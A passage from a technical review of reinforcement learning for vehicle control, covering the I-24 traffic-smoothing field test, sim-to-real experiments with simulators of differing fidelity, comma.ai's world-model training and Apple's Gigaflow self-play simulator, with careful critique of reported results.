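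The third version also penalised the fuel used by the 24 simulated drivers behind the controlled car, and the team lengthened its training horizon. The crashes stopped, and the whole platoon travelled 20% further per gallon, though the longer horizon may explain some of the improvement. In the 2021 project, the reward had worked better when it counted only the controlled car's fuel. The third version's policy still kept the largest gap it could, and the fourth version added a small penalty for that.

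### Traffic data from further ahead

The fourth version also received target speeds from a program called the Speed Planner, which ran on a central server. The planner's main input was average speeds from INRIX, a traffic data company, for stretches of road mostly 500 to 800 metres long. It smoothed these averages into a continuous speed profile for the highway. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), the planner also used data from the controlled cars and sent them its targets over the mobile network.

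The INRIX data was about three minutes old. A stop-and-go wave moving backwards at 15 km/h covers 750 metres in that time, so the planner could warn of a slowdown ahead but not locate it precisely. Lichtlé and colleagues caution that driving at exactly the target speed does not guarantee smoother traffic or reasonable gaps between cars, and they use that speed as one input among several.

### Working through the factory cruise control

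The team could control acceleration directly on only a few vehicles. To equip nearly 100, it had the fifth version adjust the cruise control's maximum speed and following gap, which any driver can change. The Rogue offers three gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the policy and changed the settings. The factory system then controlled acceleration and braking, and its safety functions stayed active.

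The team also removed the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance to it from the inputs, so that the policy would suit as many car models as possible. In their place, the policy received only a signal for whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres. Its other inputs included the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current settings and the target speed. In 2021 the controlled cars had kept a gap of roughly three seconds, longer than the Rogue's longest gap setting. To open a gap that large, the new policy had to choose a maximum speed below that of the traffic ahead.

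The reward for this version was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃Ē − c₄P

where a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, Ē is the average rate of fuel use across the platoon, and P is 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The simulator knows the gap, so it can apply this penalty even though the policy never observes the gap itself.

After test drives drew complaints about comfort, the team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. A car travelling at a steady 40 mph could receive a setting from 25 to 45 mph. The setting also had to stay between 20 and 73 mph.

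### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy that controlled acceleration on four recorded drives with different patterns of waves. They left out free-flowing drives, which would have given the policy nothing to smooth, and this made training faster. Each run replayed a random 50-second piece of a drive in front of one controlled car and 24 cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

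The claim that this policy cuts energy use by over 15% comes from the test drive with the most waves. In that drive, miles per gallon rose by 15.40% with lane changes and 4% of cars controlled, which is a fuel saving of 13.3%. Without lane changes, the fuel saving was 16.6%.

Removing the Speed Planner's targets reduced the gain without lane changes only from 19.96% to 16.87%, so most of the benefit on that drive evidently came from responding to the vehicle in front. This is weak evidence that the policy on the 100 cars would also do well without the targets, because that policy could not measure the speed or distance of the vehicle in front and so depended more on the planner.

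Jang and colleagues also simulated the cruise-control policy controlling 4% of cars. They compared it with several versions of Microaccel, a hand-designed controller. The table converts their miles-per-gallon figures into fuel saved per mile. The ranges cover two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Controller | Fuel saved at a bottleneck | Fuel saved in a stop-and-go wave | Fuel saved in free flow | Change in free-flow speed |
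|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy used on the road | 2.9% | 17.5% to 23.0% | −0.2% to 0.0% | +0.3% to +0.4% |
| Its low-speed network alone | 6.7% to 8.2% | 18.5% to 23.2% | 25.1% to 29.5% | −34.3% to −27.5% |
| Microaccel A | 4.0% to 4.9% | 9.3% to 10.7% | 14.5% | −11.6% to −11.5% |
| Microaccel F | 1.1% to 1.3% | 12.2% to 14.9% | 15.7% to 15.8% | −15.4% to −15.2% |

The low-speed network saved a lot of fuel in free flow by slowing everyone from 72 mph to about 50. To avoid this slowdown, the team used it only below 60 mph and trained a second network for higher speeds. The combined policy did much better than Microaccel in the stop-and-go wave, but slightly worse than Microaccel A at the bottleneck. These results are based on very few recorded lead vehicles. In another congested simulation, the combined policy raised miles per gallon by 9.1%, cutting fuel use by 8.3%. The expected saving on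 the road therefore depended heavily on the kind of traffic.

### Five mornings on Interstate 24

The team recruited and trained 170 drivers, who drove loops of the highway between about 6:30 and 9:30 a.m. The policy was active only on the westbound side, where the morning congestion occurs. Each day a few cars also tested the next day's software.

| Date in November 2022 | Main fleet | Problems |
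|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | Over 80 Rogues on ordinary factory cruise control | The five cars testing the policy received only default target speeds |
| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | Eight cars tested new software |
| Wednesday 16 | Over 80 Rogues with the policy | The server was offline for about 10 minutes, and the software mistook some eastbound locations for westbound ones |
| Thursday 17 | Over 80 Rogues with the policy | The server answered slowly or not at all |
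| Friday 18 | 100 Rogues with the policy | None recorded |

The whole system worked as planned only on Friday. Thursday's failure was the more serious one, because this policy relied on target speeds instead of information about the vehicle ahead. *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, puts the controlled cars at more than 2% of local traffic, while the simulations had assumed 4%.

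### Fuel use estimated from video

The measurements came from 276 cameras on roadside poles along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the highway, a system that *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes. Software locates each vehicle in the video and joins its positions into a trajectory. It produced about 600,000 trajectories each morning, but the average one lasted 18 seconds and covered 311 metres. Many vehicles therefore appear as several fragments, and the data seldom shows one car's fuel use along the whole stretch.

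Cameras cannot measure fuel use, so Jang and colleagues estimated it. They sorted vehicles into six classes, each with its own formula for calculating the rate of fuel use from speed, acceleration and road slope. Acceleration is the least reliable of these inputs because small errors in a vehicle's position become large errors in its acceleration. Software smooths the trajectories to correct these errors, but the smoothing may also remove some real braking.

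The team calculated how far each vehicle was behind the nearest active controlled car from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. They grouped the data into 50-metre bands, each with more than 2.5 million data points. Average speed, the spread of speeds and the estimated rate of fuel use all rose with distance behind a controlled car.

A second analysis used a sample of Friday's data at speeds below 23 m/s (83 km/h). It measured the joint spread of speed and acceleration using the determinant of their covariance matrix, which was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area of the spread is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

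In 2025 the team reported energy savings of 15 to 20% near the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues' 2024 article gives neither that figure nor any other percentage for fuel saved on the road. It also gives no margin of error and describes its findings as preliminary. The 15 to 20% presumably comes from comparing near and distant vehicles, but its uncertainty is hard to judge without a published calculation. Although there are millions of data points, those within one trajectory are closely related and a single wave affects hundreds of vehicles, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of separate waves on three mornings.

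### Whether the controlled cars caused the difference

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. They compared against traffic further behind those cars, which may have differed for other reasons. Cars, including the controlled ones, travel closer together in slow, dense traffic, so a short distance to the nearest controlled car is partly a sign of congestion. That alone could explain why speeds were lower near controlled cars. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds to the policy, which slows down to open a gap, but the data fit both explanations.

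The lower speeds also complicate the fuel result. The formulas give fuel use per unit of time, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second. If a car burns 10% less fuel per second but travels 10% more slowly, it uses the same amount of fuel per mile. The reported trends therefore do not show whether vehicles near the controlled cars used less fuel per mile.

Active cars may also have been in calmer traffic to begin with. On a Toyota in the same test, the factory system switched the controller off after a close cut-in or very hard braking ahead. If the Rogues' systems did the same, vehicles in the most turbulent traffic would more often have been classified as far from an active car.

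Comparing whole days avoids these problems but introduces others. Jang and colleagues treat Tuesday as the day without controlled cars, but the weather was bad that day. They conclude that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, although in a chart caption they describe Friday's standard deviation as higher than Tuesday's. They also judge comparisons between days unreliable because traffic patterns change so much. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) supports this caution. It estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed between 17% and 89% of the congestion on part of the same highway, depending on which of eight congested days was studied. Because days can differ this much, comparing one Friday with one Tuesday cannot isolate the policy's effect.

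### A hand-designed controller in the same test

On the Wednesday, Hayat and colleagues ran a controller without reinforcement learning on one Toyota RAV4. It calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

- One keeps the car below the highest speed at which it could still stop safely.
- Another steers the speed towards a target, which is either the Speed Planner's or the recent average speed of the vehicle ahead.
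- The last responds to braking ahead with the gentlest constant deceleration that would still be safe if the vehicle in front continued to a stop.

The safe speed is

v_safe = √(2b(h − s₀ + v_lead² / (2b_lead)))

where h is the gap, s₀ is a safety distance, v_lead is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and b and b_lead are the hardest braking that the two vehicles can manage. For example, suppose both can brake at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and the gap exceeds the safety distance by 20 metres. The safe speed is then 18.4 m/s. Engineers can check a rule like this directly, whereas a neural network's behaviour has to be tested case by case.

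Hayat and colleagues analysed one stop-and-go wave. In the RAV4's lane, speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 52% lower, at 9.4 m²/s², among those up to 400 metres behind it. This comparison is better than one between near and distant followers because the vehicles ahead and behind met the same wave. In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the wave continued through the whole area.

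The effect faded with distance. The table compares the vehicles behind the car with those up to 1,400 metres ahead.

| Vehicles included behind the car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In their introduction, Hayat and colleagues mention a 50% reduction over 1.4 km behind the car, but their detailed results show this only for about the first 600 metres. The analysis covers one car and one wave. More than 80 Rogues were on the same highway that morning, so some of the surrounding traffic may already have been smoother than usual. The paper does not report fuel use.

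Their result shows that a controller can smooth a wave on a real highway without a learned policy. It does not show which approach is better, because the RAV4's controller could measure the vehicle ahead and the Rogues' policy could not. Simulations by the same research programme also suggest that hand-designed rules can do well. Across ten scenarios that Jang and colleagues describe, a hand-designed controller with live data from further ahead saved an average of 16.57% of energy, while a network trained to imitate it without that data saved 14.50%.

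### From nearby vehicles to the whole road

Any fuel saving close behind the controlled cars would be smaller when averaged over the whole road. If one car in 50 is controlled and vehicles in a lane are 25 metres apart, the controlled cars are 1,250 metres apart. If each one cuts fuel use by 15% for the 600 metres behind it and no further, the lane saves about 7% overall. The figure could be higher if the smoothing from one car helps the next, or lower if drivers overtake and disturb the neighbouring lanes. The team assigned no Rogues to the leftmost lane, so any benefit there would have been indirect.

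Measuring the fuel saving for the whole road would require total fuel use and total distance travelled, with and without the policy, in comparable traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses a much larger sample of ordinary traffic, recorded by the same cameras on weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024, excluding holidays with light traffic and days with major disruptions. But it estimates how much smoothing could reduce emissions, not how much the 100 cars reduced them in 2022.

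## Simulators of different fidelity compared on real cars

Both highway deployments used a policy trained in one simulator, so the road tests cannot show whether a more detailed simulator would have produced better driving. A few experiments examine this by changing the simulator, or how its policy connects to the vehicle, and testing the result on hardware. Most used small or slow vehicles on private ground. The exception is work by comma.ai, a company whose driver-assistance software runs in its customers' own cars.

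### Moving up and down a chain of simulators

*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) lets the agent, the program that learns, decide when it has practised enough in simulation. Engineers usually make that decision. The simulators form a chain from least to most realistic, with the real car at the top, and the agent works at the lowest level that can still provide new information. It can also move back down the chain, whereas earlier methods only passed knowledge up.

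In the simplest version, the agent has a list of actions and must find the one with the highest average reward:

1. The agent starts in the cheapest simulator and assumes that every untried action earns the maximum possible reward, which encourages it to try them.
2. It picks the action with the highest estimate. After a set number of trials, it replaces the estimate with the average reward it has observed.
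3. Once it has tried the leading action often enough, it moves up a level. It takes its estimates along as upper limits, so it does not spend expensive trials on actions that did badly below.
4. If the leading action does worse at the higher level, another action takes the lead. If the agent has not tried the new leader enough in the simulator below, it goes back down. It takes its new measurements with it, and they overwrite the simulator's own results.
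5. The search ends when the agent has tried the leading action often enough at the top level.

Returning to a lower-fidelity simulator helps when the actions that look best in simulation fail in reality. Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with five actions, each of which needs 20 trials at any level of fidelity. The table gives the actions' average rewards.

| Level | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
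|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crudest simulator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Better simulator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Real task | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Without simulators, the agent needs 100 real trials. One-way transfer reduces this to 80. The two-way method reduces it to 60, because the agent can return from the real task to the better simulator and run 20 of the trials there.

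In driving, an action also affects what happens later, so the full method learns the outcome of each action in each state, such as a particular speed and position on the track. The agent moves up to the next level of fidelity after enough consecutive states in which it already knows what its chosen action will do.

### What the method guarantees

The guarantees assume that each simulator is at least as optimistic as the level above it, within a tolerance β:

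Qᵢ₊₁(s, a) ≤ Qᵢ(s, a) + βᵢ

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, and i is the level in the chain. Crude vehicle models often meet this condition because they leave out things that can go wrong. For example, a simulator in which the car never skids overestimates the reward for fast cornering.

Cutler and colleagues prove that, in the version with a simple list of actions, every action the agent tries on the real system is, with high probability, either close to the best or one that only a real trial could rule out. In the worst case, the agent needs no more real trials than it would with one-way transfer. It changes level at most A × D times, where A is the number of actions and D the number of levels. For the full method, they prove a limit on how many unfamiliar states the agent meets on the real system,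 but not that it needed to visit them all.

The condition fails when a simulator is too pessimistic. An action that scores badly in simulation may then never be tried on a real car, even if it would work well there. Simulated traffic can easily cause this problem, since a merge that real drivers would allow can end in a collision with a replayed car. The guarantees therefore apply better to simulators that simplify vehicle dynamics than to those that simplify traffic.

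### Fewer trials on a remote-controlled car

Cutler and colleagues tested the method on a 1/16-scale rally car on an indoor track. The agent chose the radius and speed for each part of the lap, and a conventional controller did the steering. The agent lost reward for every second the lap took and received a large penalty for leaving the track. The crudest simulator assumed that the car followed the requested path perfectly. The better one included wheel slip, with tyre properties estimated from tests of the car, but became less accurate above about 2 m/s.

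In the first experiment, the agent chose one of 125 combinations of a radius and two speeds for a three-lap run. Each combination needed two real runs to allow for noise, so a search without simulators would have taken at least 250 real runs. The two-way method and one-way transfer both found the best combination within 60 real runs, and the two-way method used fewer than half as many as one-way transfer. In the second experiment, the agent made a new choice at each of the lap's four segments, and the two-way method needed 35% fewer real samples. These figures are averages of three learning runs.

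Lap times were about 3.7 seconds with either method. Learning finished on the real car, so errors in the simulators could waste trials but did not have to remain in the final policy. Even the crudest simulator helped by ruling out choices that were too slow, while the slip model ruled out those too fast for the bends. A full-size car in traffic could not learn this way, because its last stage of training would include real skids and collisions.

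Later work also finished training on the real system. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2017) added a statistical model to speed up learning. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020), Chisari, Liniger and colleagues trained a policy for a miniature race car on a fairly simple vehicle model with randomized properties. The policy drove the real car without further training, but a conventional controller that plans ahead with a vehicle model did better. Three hours of real driving data brought the policy's lap times close to the controller's and halved the policy's track-limit violations.

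### Splitting a task into subtasks

A policy for a larger vehicle has to be trained mostly in simulation, so developers need an easy way to correct it when a field test fails. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) divided a drive around a building into ten possible subtasks, each with its own small policy. They used a Warthog, a four-wheeled ground robot, and limited it to 2 m/s.

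Each subtask has entry and exit conditions. The robot must start within 3 metres of a given position and 0.5 radians (29°) of a given heading, and finish within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of the next ones. The exit conditions of one subtask fall inside the entry conditions of the next, so the policies can run in sequence. If each succeeds with at least probability p from anywhere in its entry region, a route of n subtasks succeeds with at least probability

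p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The target success rate for the whole route was 95%. After training, Neary and colleagues estimated each subtask's success rate from 100 runs in their low-fidelity simulator. The rates for six subtasks were 100%, 98%, 100%, 100%, 90% and 97%, which multiply to 86%. The software identified the 90% subtask as too unreliable, and further training raised its rate to 100%, which brought the product to 95%.

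This result depends on how accurate the estimates are. A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 runs could have a true success rate of 97%, and six policies at 97% would complete the route only 83% of the time. The estimates also describe performance in the simulator, so the guarantee holds for the robot only if the simulator is accurate.

The low-fidelity simulator used a game engine's physics and gave the policy the robot's exact position. The high-fidelity simulator added the robot's complete software, including noisy position estimates and irregular delays between programs. It could not run faster than real time, so it was too slow for training and the group used it only as a check. On the first route, it predicted the robot's path very closely.

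The group then blocked that route with a barricade. The software planned a route around the other side of the building, kept two of the existing policies and trained four new ones. The new combination succeeded in all five high-fidelity runs but failed on the robot, because one policy never reached the required heading. The likely cause was loose gravel, which affected how the robot turned. The high-fidelity simulator used the same physics as the low-fidelity one, so its extra detail did not help with this problem. Neary and colleagues made the turn gentler and retrained three subtasks, after which the robot completed the route consistently.

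### A simple and a detailed model of the same vehicle

For a full-size car, the most direct comparison is Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*. They trained policies to steer a Siemens Simrod, an electric test car, along a given path. A conventional controller managed its speed. The reward at each step was

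r = (1 − |θ|/θ_max)(1 − |d|/d_max)(1 − |ω|)

where θ is the error in heading, d is the lateral distance from the path and ω is the steering rate. Because the terms multiply, a policy that is far from the path earns almost nothing, however smoothly it steers.

The simple simulator used a bicycle model. The detailed one used a digital twin, a model of this particular car with 15 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its parts to move). The researchers randomized the twin's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness. Because of this detail, 100,000 steps took 11.7 hours, compared with 42 minutes for the bicycle model.

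Training began with computer-generated paths and, for two of the policies, continued with paths recorded while a person drove the Simrod around the company car park. These recordings provided the shape of the paths, but the simulator still computed the car's response to steering. The table gives each policy's average lateral error.

| Vehicle model in training | Paths in training | Error in simulation | Error on the car |
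|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Generated, then recorded | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Detailed | Generated only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Bicycle | Generated, then recorded | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |

The policy trained on the bicycle model did best in simulation, even though the researchers ran its simulated tests on the detailed model. It fell well behind on the car. Anyone choosing a policy by its simulated score would have picked the wrong one, so the result matters for simulators used in testing as well as in training.

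The 33.3% gain from real data is the reduction in real-car error between the two policies trained on the detailed model: (52.5 − 35) / 52.5. It is not a reduction in the sim-to-real gap. The policy trained only on generated paths had no gap in the usual sense, since its average error was lower on the car than in simulation. The same calculation gives the detailed model a 28.6% advantage over the bicycle model: (49 − 35) / 49.

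The results for each path are less consistent than these averages:

| Test path | Detailed model, recorded paths | Detailed model, generated paths only | Bicycle model, recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 cm | 50 cm | 57 cm |
| 6 | 22 cm | 62 cm | 45 cm |
| 7 | 21 cm | 47 cm | 45 cm |
| 8 | 39 cm | 51 cm | No result |

Voogd and colleagues do not explain the missing result on Path 8. Leaving out that path for all three policies gives averages of 34, 53 and 49 cm and does not change the ranking. But if the bicycle-model policy could not complete the path, its average makes that policy look better than it was. The policy that did best overall had the largest error on Path 3.

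Path 3 shows a problem with measuring the gap as the ratio of error on the car to error in simulation. The bicycle-model policy and the best policy had almost the same error on the car, at 57 and 59 cm. But the bicycle-model policy had done much better in simulation, with an error of about 12 cm compared with 37 cm, so its ratio was 4.75 while the best policy's was 1.60.

The gains have several possible explanations. The policy with recorded paths was a further-trained version of the one without them, so some of its improvement may have come from extra training, although performance on generated paths had levelled off. The car tests took place in a car park, where the bends may have resembled those in the recordings. The bicycle model also has no suspension or tyre stiffness to randomize, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from using a detailed model and how much from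 varying it. The researchers trained four policies but report results for three. The missing one is presumably the bicycle model with generated paths only, which would have shown whether recorded paths help a simple model too.

Experiments on small cars support using randomization. Of the three multi-agent policies in *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (2022), the one trained without randomization earned the highest reward in simulation and the lowest on the real cars. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) compared two policies that did equally well in simulation, and the one trained with randomization did better on the real vehicle. Some self-play systems also vary steering and acceleration during training without including the settings in the policy's input.

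### When a simple vehicle model is enough

Voogd and colleagues conclude that a high-fidelity model is necessary, and they contrast this with the findings of Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. In that experiment, a four-legged robot called Spot had to navigate an office lobby using depth images. Some policies trained in a simulator that moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it. Others trained with simulated leg forces and ground contact. On the real robot, the policies from the simpler simulator reached the goal in all 15 attempts. The others succeeded in 40% or about 67% of attempts, depending on the simulation software.

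Policies trained in the simple simulator worked better on the real robot partly because that simulator ran faster. In one comparison, it produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. Truong and colleagues also found that policies trained with detailed physics had adapted to that simulator's errors. Adding measured differences between the Spot robot's commanded and actual speeds to the simple simulator made the robot's routes slightly more efficient.

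The two studies may disagree because their policies controlled different things. Spot's manufacturer supplies a controller that turns a desired speed into leg movements, so the policy did not have to learn how the legs work. The Simrod's policy set the steering rate itself and had to deal directly with the car's delays and tyre behaviour. The 100 Rogues on Interstate 24 were closer to Spot, because their factory cruise control carried out the policy's settings.

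A research group in Munich has since tried this arrangement on full-size vehicles. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025), the policy drives a virtual car that obeys the bicycle model, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow it. The real car's acceleration is

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5Δx + 1.0Δv

where Δx is how far the real car is behind its reference point, in metres, and Δv is how much slower it is, in metres per second. If it is 0.2 m behind and 0.1 m/s too slow, the controller adds 0.4 m/s². If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step, and if the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

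On a 1.9 km paved route at up to 40 km/h, the real car was on average 2.9 cm from the virtual car's path. The 35 cm figure for the Simrod measures distance from the path the policy was supposed to follow, so the two figures are not comparable. The test did not include a comparison run in which the policy controlled the car directly.

Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) compare simulators of different fidelity on real vehicles in *MILER*. They trained a policy for one billion steps in a simulator with a bicycle model and maps that divide the ground into drivable, semi-drivable and non-drivable areas. The policy then drove two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, around a 3 km track with hairpin bends, obstacles and tall grass. The vehicles covered 17.3 km at up to 33.6 km/h without human intervention. One of them stopped on its last lap, in rain and fading light, when its perception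 software made a gap look too narrow.

When the researchers removed the virtual car and sent the policy's commands straight to one of the vehicles, the vehicle sometimes swung from side to side and reacted late. On the track, it failed to get around the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. Because the policy and its training were unchanged, the failure is good evidence that the tracking controller had made up for the simple vehicle model, though it is only one reported failure. Steinecker and colleagues (2025) also caution that the method may fail when the real car behaves very differently from the bicycle model, as in a drift.

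Once the vehicle's response was under control, perception errors mattered more. The researchers drove both vehicles around a simpler track and compared their speeds at the same places. The speeds differed by an average of 0.32 m/s when each vehicle used its own cameras and lidar, and by 0.15 m/s when both received identical input from a map.

### comma.ai's two image simulators

comma.ai makes openpilot, software that steers and controls a car's speed while the driver supervises. Its policy works from camera images, so its simulators must produce them. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two ways of doing so.

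The reprojective simulator starts with a recorded image and an estimate of the distance to every point in it. It calculates where those points would appear from a slightly different position and fills in any areas that were hidden. The car moves exactly as commanded, but other road users do not react to it, and the images contain errors, especially around reflections and lights at night. These errors grow as the car moves away from its recorded position, so comma.ai typically limits the distance to less than 4 metres.

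That limit makes it hard to teach speed control. A simulated car that brakes at 1 m/s² is 4 metres behind the recorded one after 2.8 seconds, having slowed by only 10 km/h. comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* (2026) attributes earlier models' unreliable choice of highway speed to this lack of training in speed control.

The appearance of the image errors also depends on how far the simulated car has moved from the recorded position. The policy could therefore learn to steer back by recognising the errors instead of the lane. This skill is useless on a real road, where there are no such errors.

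The other simulator is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the car's movement. The version used for openpilot 0.11 has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (almost five years) of driving video. For each simulated drive, it receives two seconds of video from before the drive and one second from after it. The later video shows where the recorded car ended up, so the world model can generate a way back after a deviation, along with the matching camera images. The policy learns to predict the plan that the world model outputs. This is imitation learning in closed loop, so the policy is trained to recover from its own mistakes.

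The world model generates 12.2 frames per second on one GPU, which is only 2.4 times real time at five frames per simulated second. At that rate, a billion frames would take 2.6 years. This speed is probably workable because the recommended plans mean the policy does not have to discover good driving by trial and error. Switching from reprojection to the world model gave better images and a wider range of movement, but the world model follows commanded movements less exactly.

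comma.ai introduced the two simulators in stages:

| openpilot version | Change in training |
|---|---|
| 0.8.15 | Reprojection for a policy that plans steering |
| 0.9.0 | Reprojection for speed planning as well |
| 0.10 (2025) | Plans from the world model, images still from reprojection |
| 0.11 (2026) | Plans and images both from the world model |

Goff and colleagues report that policies trained this way perform well in users' cars. The evidence for version 0.11 comes from drivers' choices. According to *openpilot 0.11*, users of the development version now prefer Experimental mode, in which the learned policy controls speed, to openpilot's conventional adaptive cruise control, and the mode's share of driving is the highest of any version. comma.ai also reports better reactions around parked cars.

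These results have an advantage over the track tests because they come from ordinary drivers on public roads. But they measure preference, and drivers may prefer a policy because it drives more smoothly or confidently, even if it is no safer. People who install development software may also be unusually willing to try a new mode. A fairer comparison would give similar groups of drivers policies that differed only in their training simulator, and count interventions per kilometre. comma.ai also expects that a policy smaller than its world model will not be able to cheat, but the usage figures do not test this.

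Earlier research provides some independent support for building simulators from real images. The survey *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) describes a system that created new viewpoints from recorded drives. On real roads, policies trained with this system recovered from mistakes more often than policies trained by standard imitation learning or with domain randomization.

### Which kind of fidelity mattered

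| Experiment | Hardware test | Fidelity that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Cutler and colleagues | One 1/16-scale car, three learning runs per method | Tyre slip at higher speeds |
| Neary and colleagues | One ground robot, two routes | Grip on loose ground |
| Voogd and colleagues | One car, three or four paths per policy | The car's response to steering, and realistic paths |
| Truong and colleagues | One legged robot, 15 attempts per type of policy | Little gain from detailed physics; faster simulation helped more |
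| *MILER* | Two vehicles, one main track | Vehicle response without the tracking controller, perception with it |
| comma.ai | Users' cars on public roads | Image quality and range of movement |

Together, the experiments suggest that a simulator can leave out whatever another part of the vehicle reliably handles. A policy trained with a bicycle model worked when a controller corrected the difference between the virtual and real cars, but failed when it controlled the vehicle directly. This explanation also fits the results from Spot and the Simrod, but no experiment has tested it by comparing policies trained with simple and detailed models on the same car, with and without a tracking controller.

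The individual numbers are unlikely to carry over to other vehicles. On the Simrod, the detailed model's average advantage over the bicycle model was 14 cm, while the best policy's error varied by 38 cm between paths. A different set of four paths could have produced a much larger or smaller advantage. Repeating the training could also have changed the result, since reinforcement learning produces somewhat different policies each time.

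The full-size cars in the track tests also stayed below about 40 km/h. At higher speeds, tyres are more likely to slip, and a delay of a tenth of a second matters more because the car travels further before it responds. None of the track tests in the table included moving traffic, so they provide no evidence about how realistic simulated drivers need to be.

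## Gigaflow and its successors, trained by self-play without human driving data

Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, uses simpler vehicle models than the track tests in the previous section but adds moving traffic. It fills city streets with up to 150 road users, all controlled by one policy. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report that this policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data, then outscored the best specialised policies on three benchmarks. They tested it only in simulation. Two later systems, TerraZero and OpenGigaflow, have reached similar scores with the same basic method.

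### Roads and traffic in Gigaflow

Gigaflow starts from eight CARLA maps with 136 km of drivable lanes in total. The developers stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 variants. In each simulated world, between one and 150 vehicles appear at random positions and receive random destinations, some with up to three waypoints. Merges and traffic jams arise without scripting because many vehicles try to use the same road.

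The traffic lights vary even more than the roads. Each light has its own random timing, some lights are missing, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work. Red lights last at most 10 seconds, because reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, and during a long wait the policy would get more reward by running the light. The trained policy still waits at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

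Some simulated drivers are made to drive badly. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. Training excludes these drivers' experience, so the policy learns to avoid them without learning to drive like them.

### What the policy observes and how its vehicle moves

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write the policy as π(a | W, S, A, C), where a is the action, W is the map, S is the vehicle's own state, A is the other road users, and C is a set of numbers describing the vehicle and its driving style.

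The map has two levels of detail. Up to 80 points, spaced 40 metres apart along the lanes, show the road network within 200 metres. Each point includes its remaining distance to the destination, much as a satellite navigation system would. Another 80 points, about 1 metre apart, trace the nearest road edges for tight manoeuvres. During training, the simulator randomly hides about half of these points, which saves memory and roughly imitates sensor noise.

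The policy also receives the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. It does not receive their acceleration, destinations or driving styles. The limit of 20 excludes the most distant road users first, so the policy would still see a nearby cyclist behind a parked van, who could be hidden on a real street.

Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 actions, which combine four rates of change in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. Forward acceleration follows

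aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + C_throttle × j × Δt

where j is the chosen rate of change, Δt is 0.3 seconds, and C_throttle is between 0.8 and 1.25. With j at 4 m/s³, a typical car gains 1.2 m/s² of acceleration in one step, the least responsive car 0.96 and the most responsive 1.5.

A bicycle model turns the sideways acceleration into a path whose curvature is that acceleration divided by the square of the speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² follows a circle with a radius of 50 metres. The model limits the steering angle and how fast it can change, but leaves out tyre slip and any delay before the vehicle responds.

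The policy receives the value of C_throttle and the matching value for steering. On a real car, engineers would have to measure these values.

### Reward conditioning

Gigaflow uses reward conditioning to avoid the uniform traffic that self-play with identical drivers would produce. Each vehicle gets its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as inputs, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights.

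The reward adds up terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing and red lights, along with a small charge for time. The collision term is

R = −(α + 0.1v)

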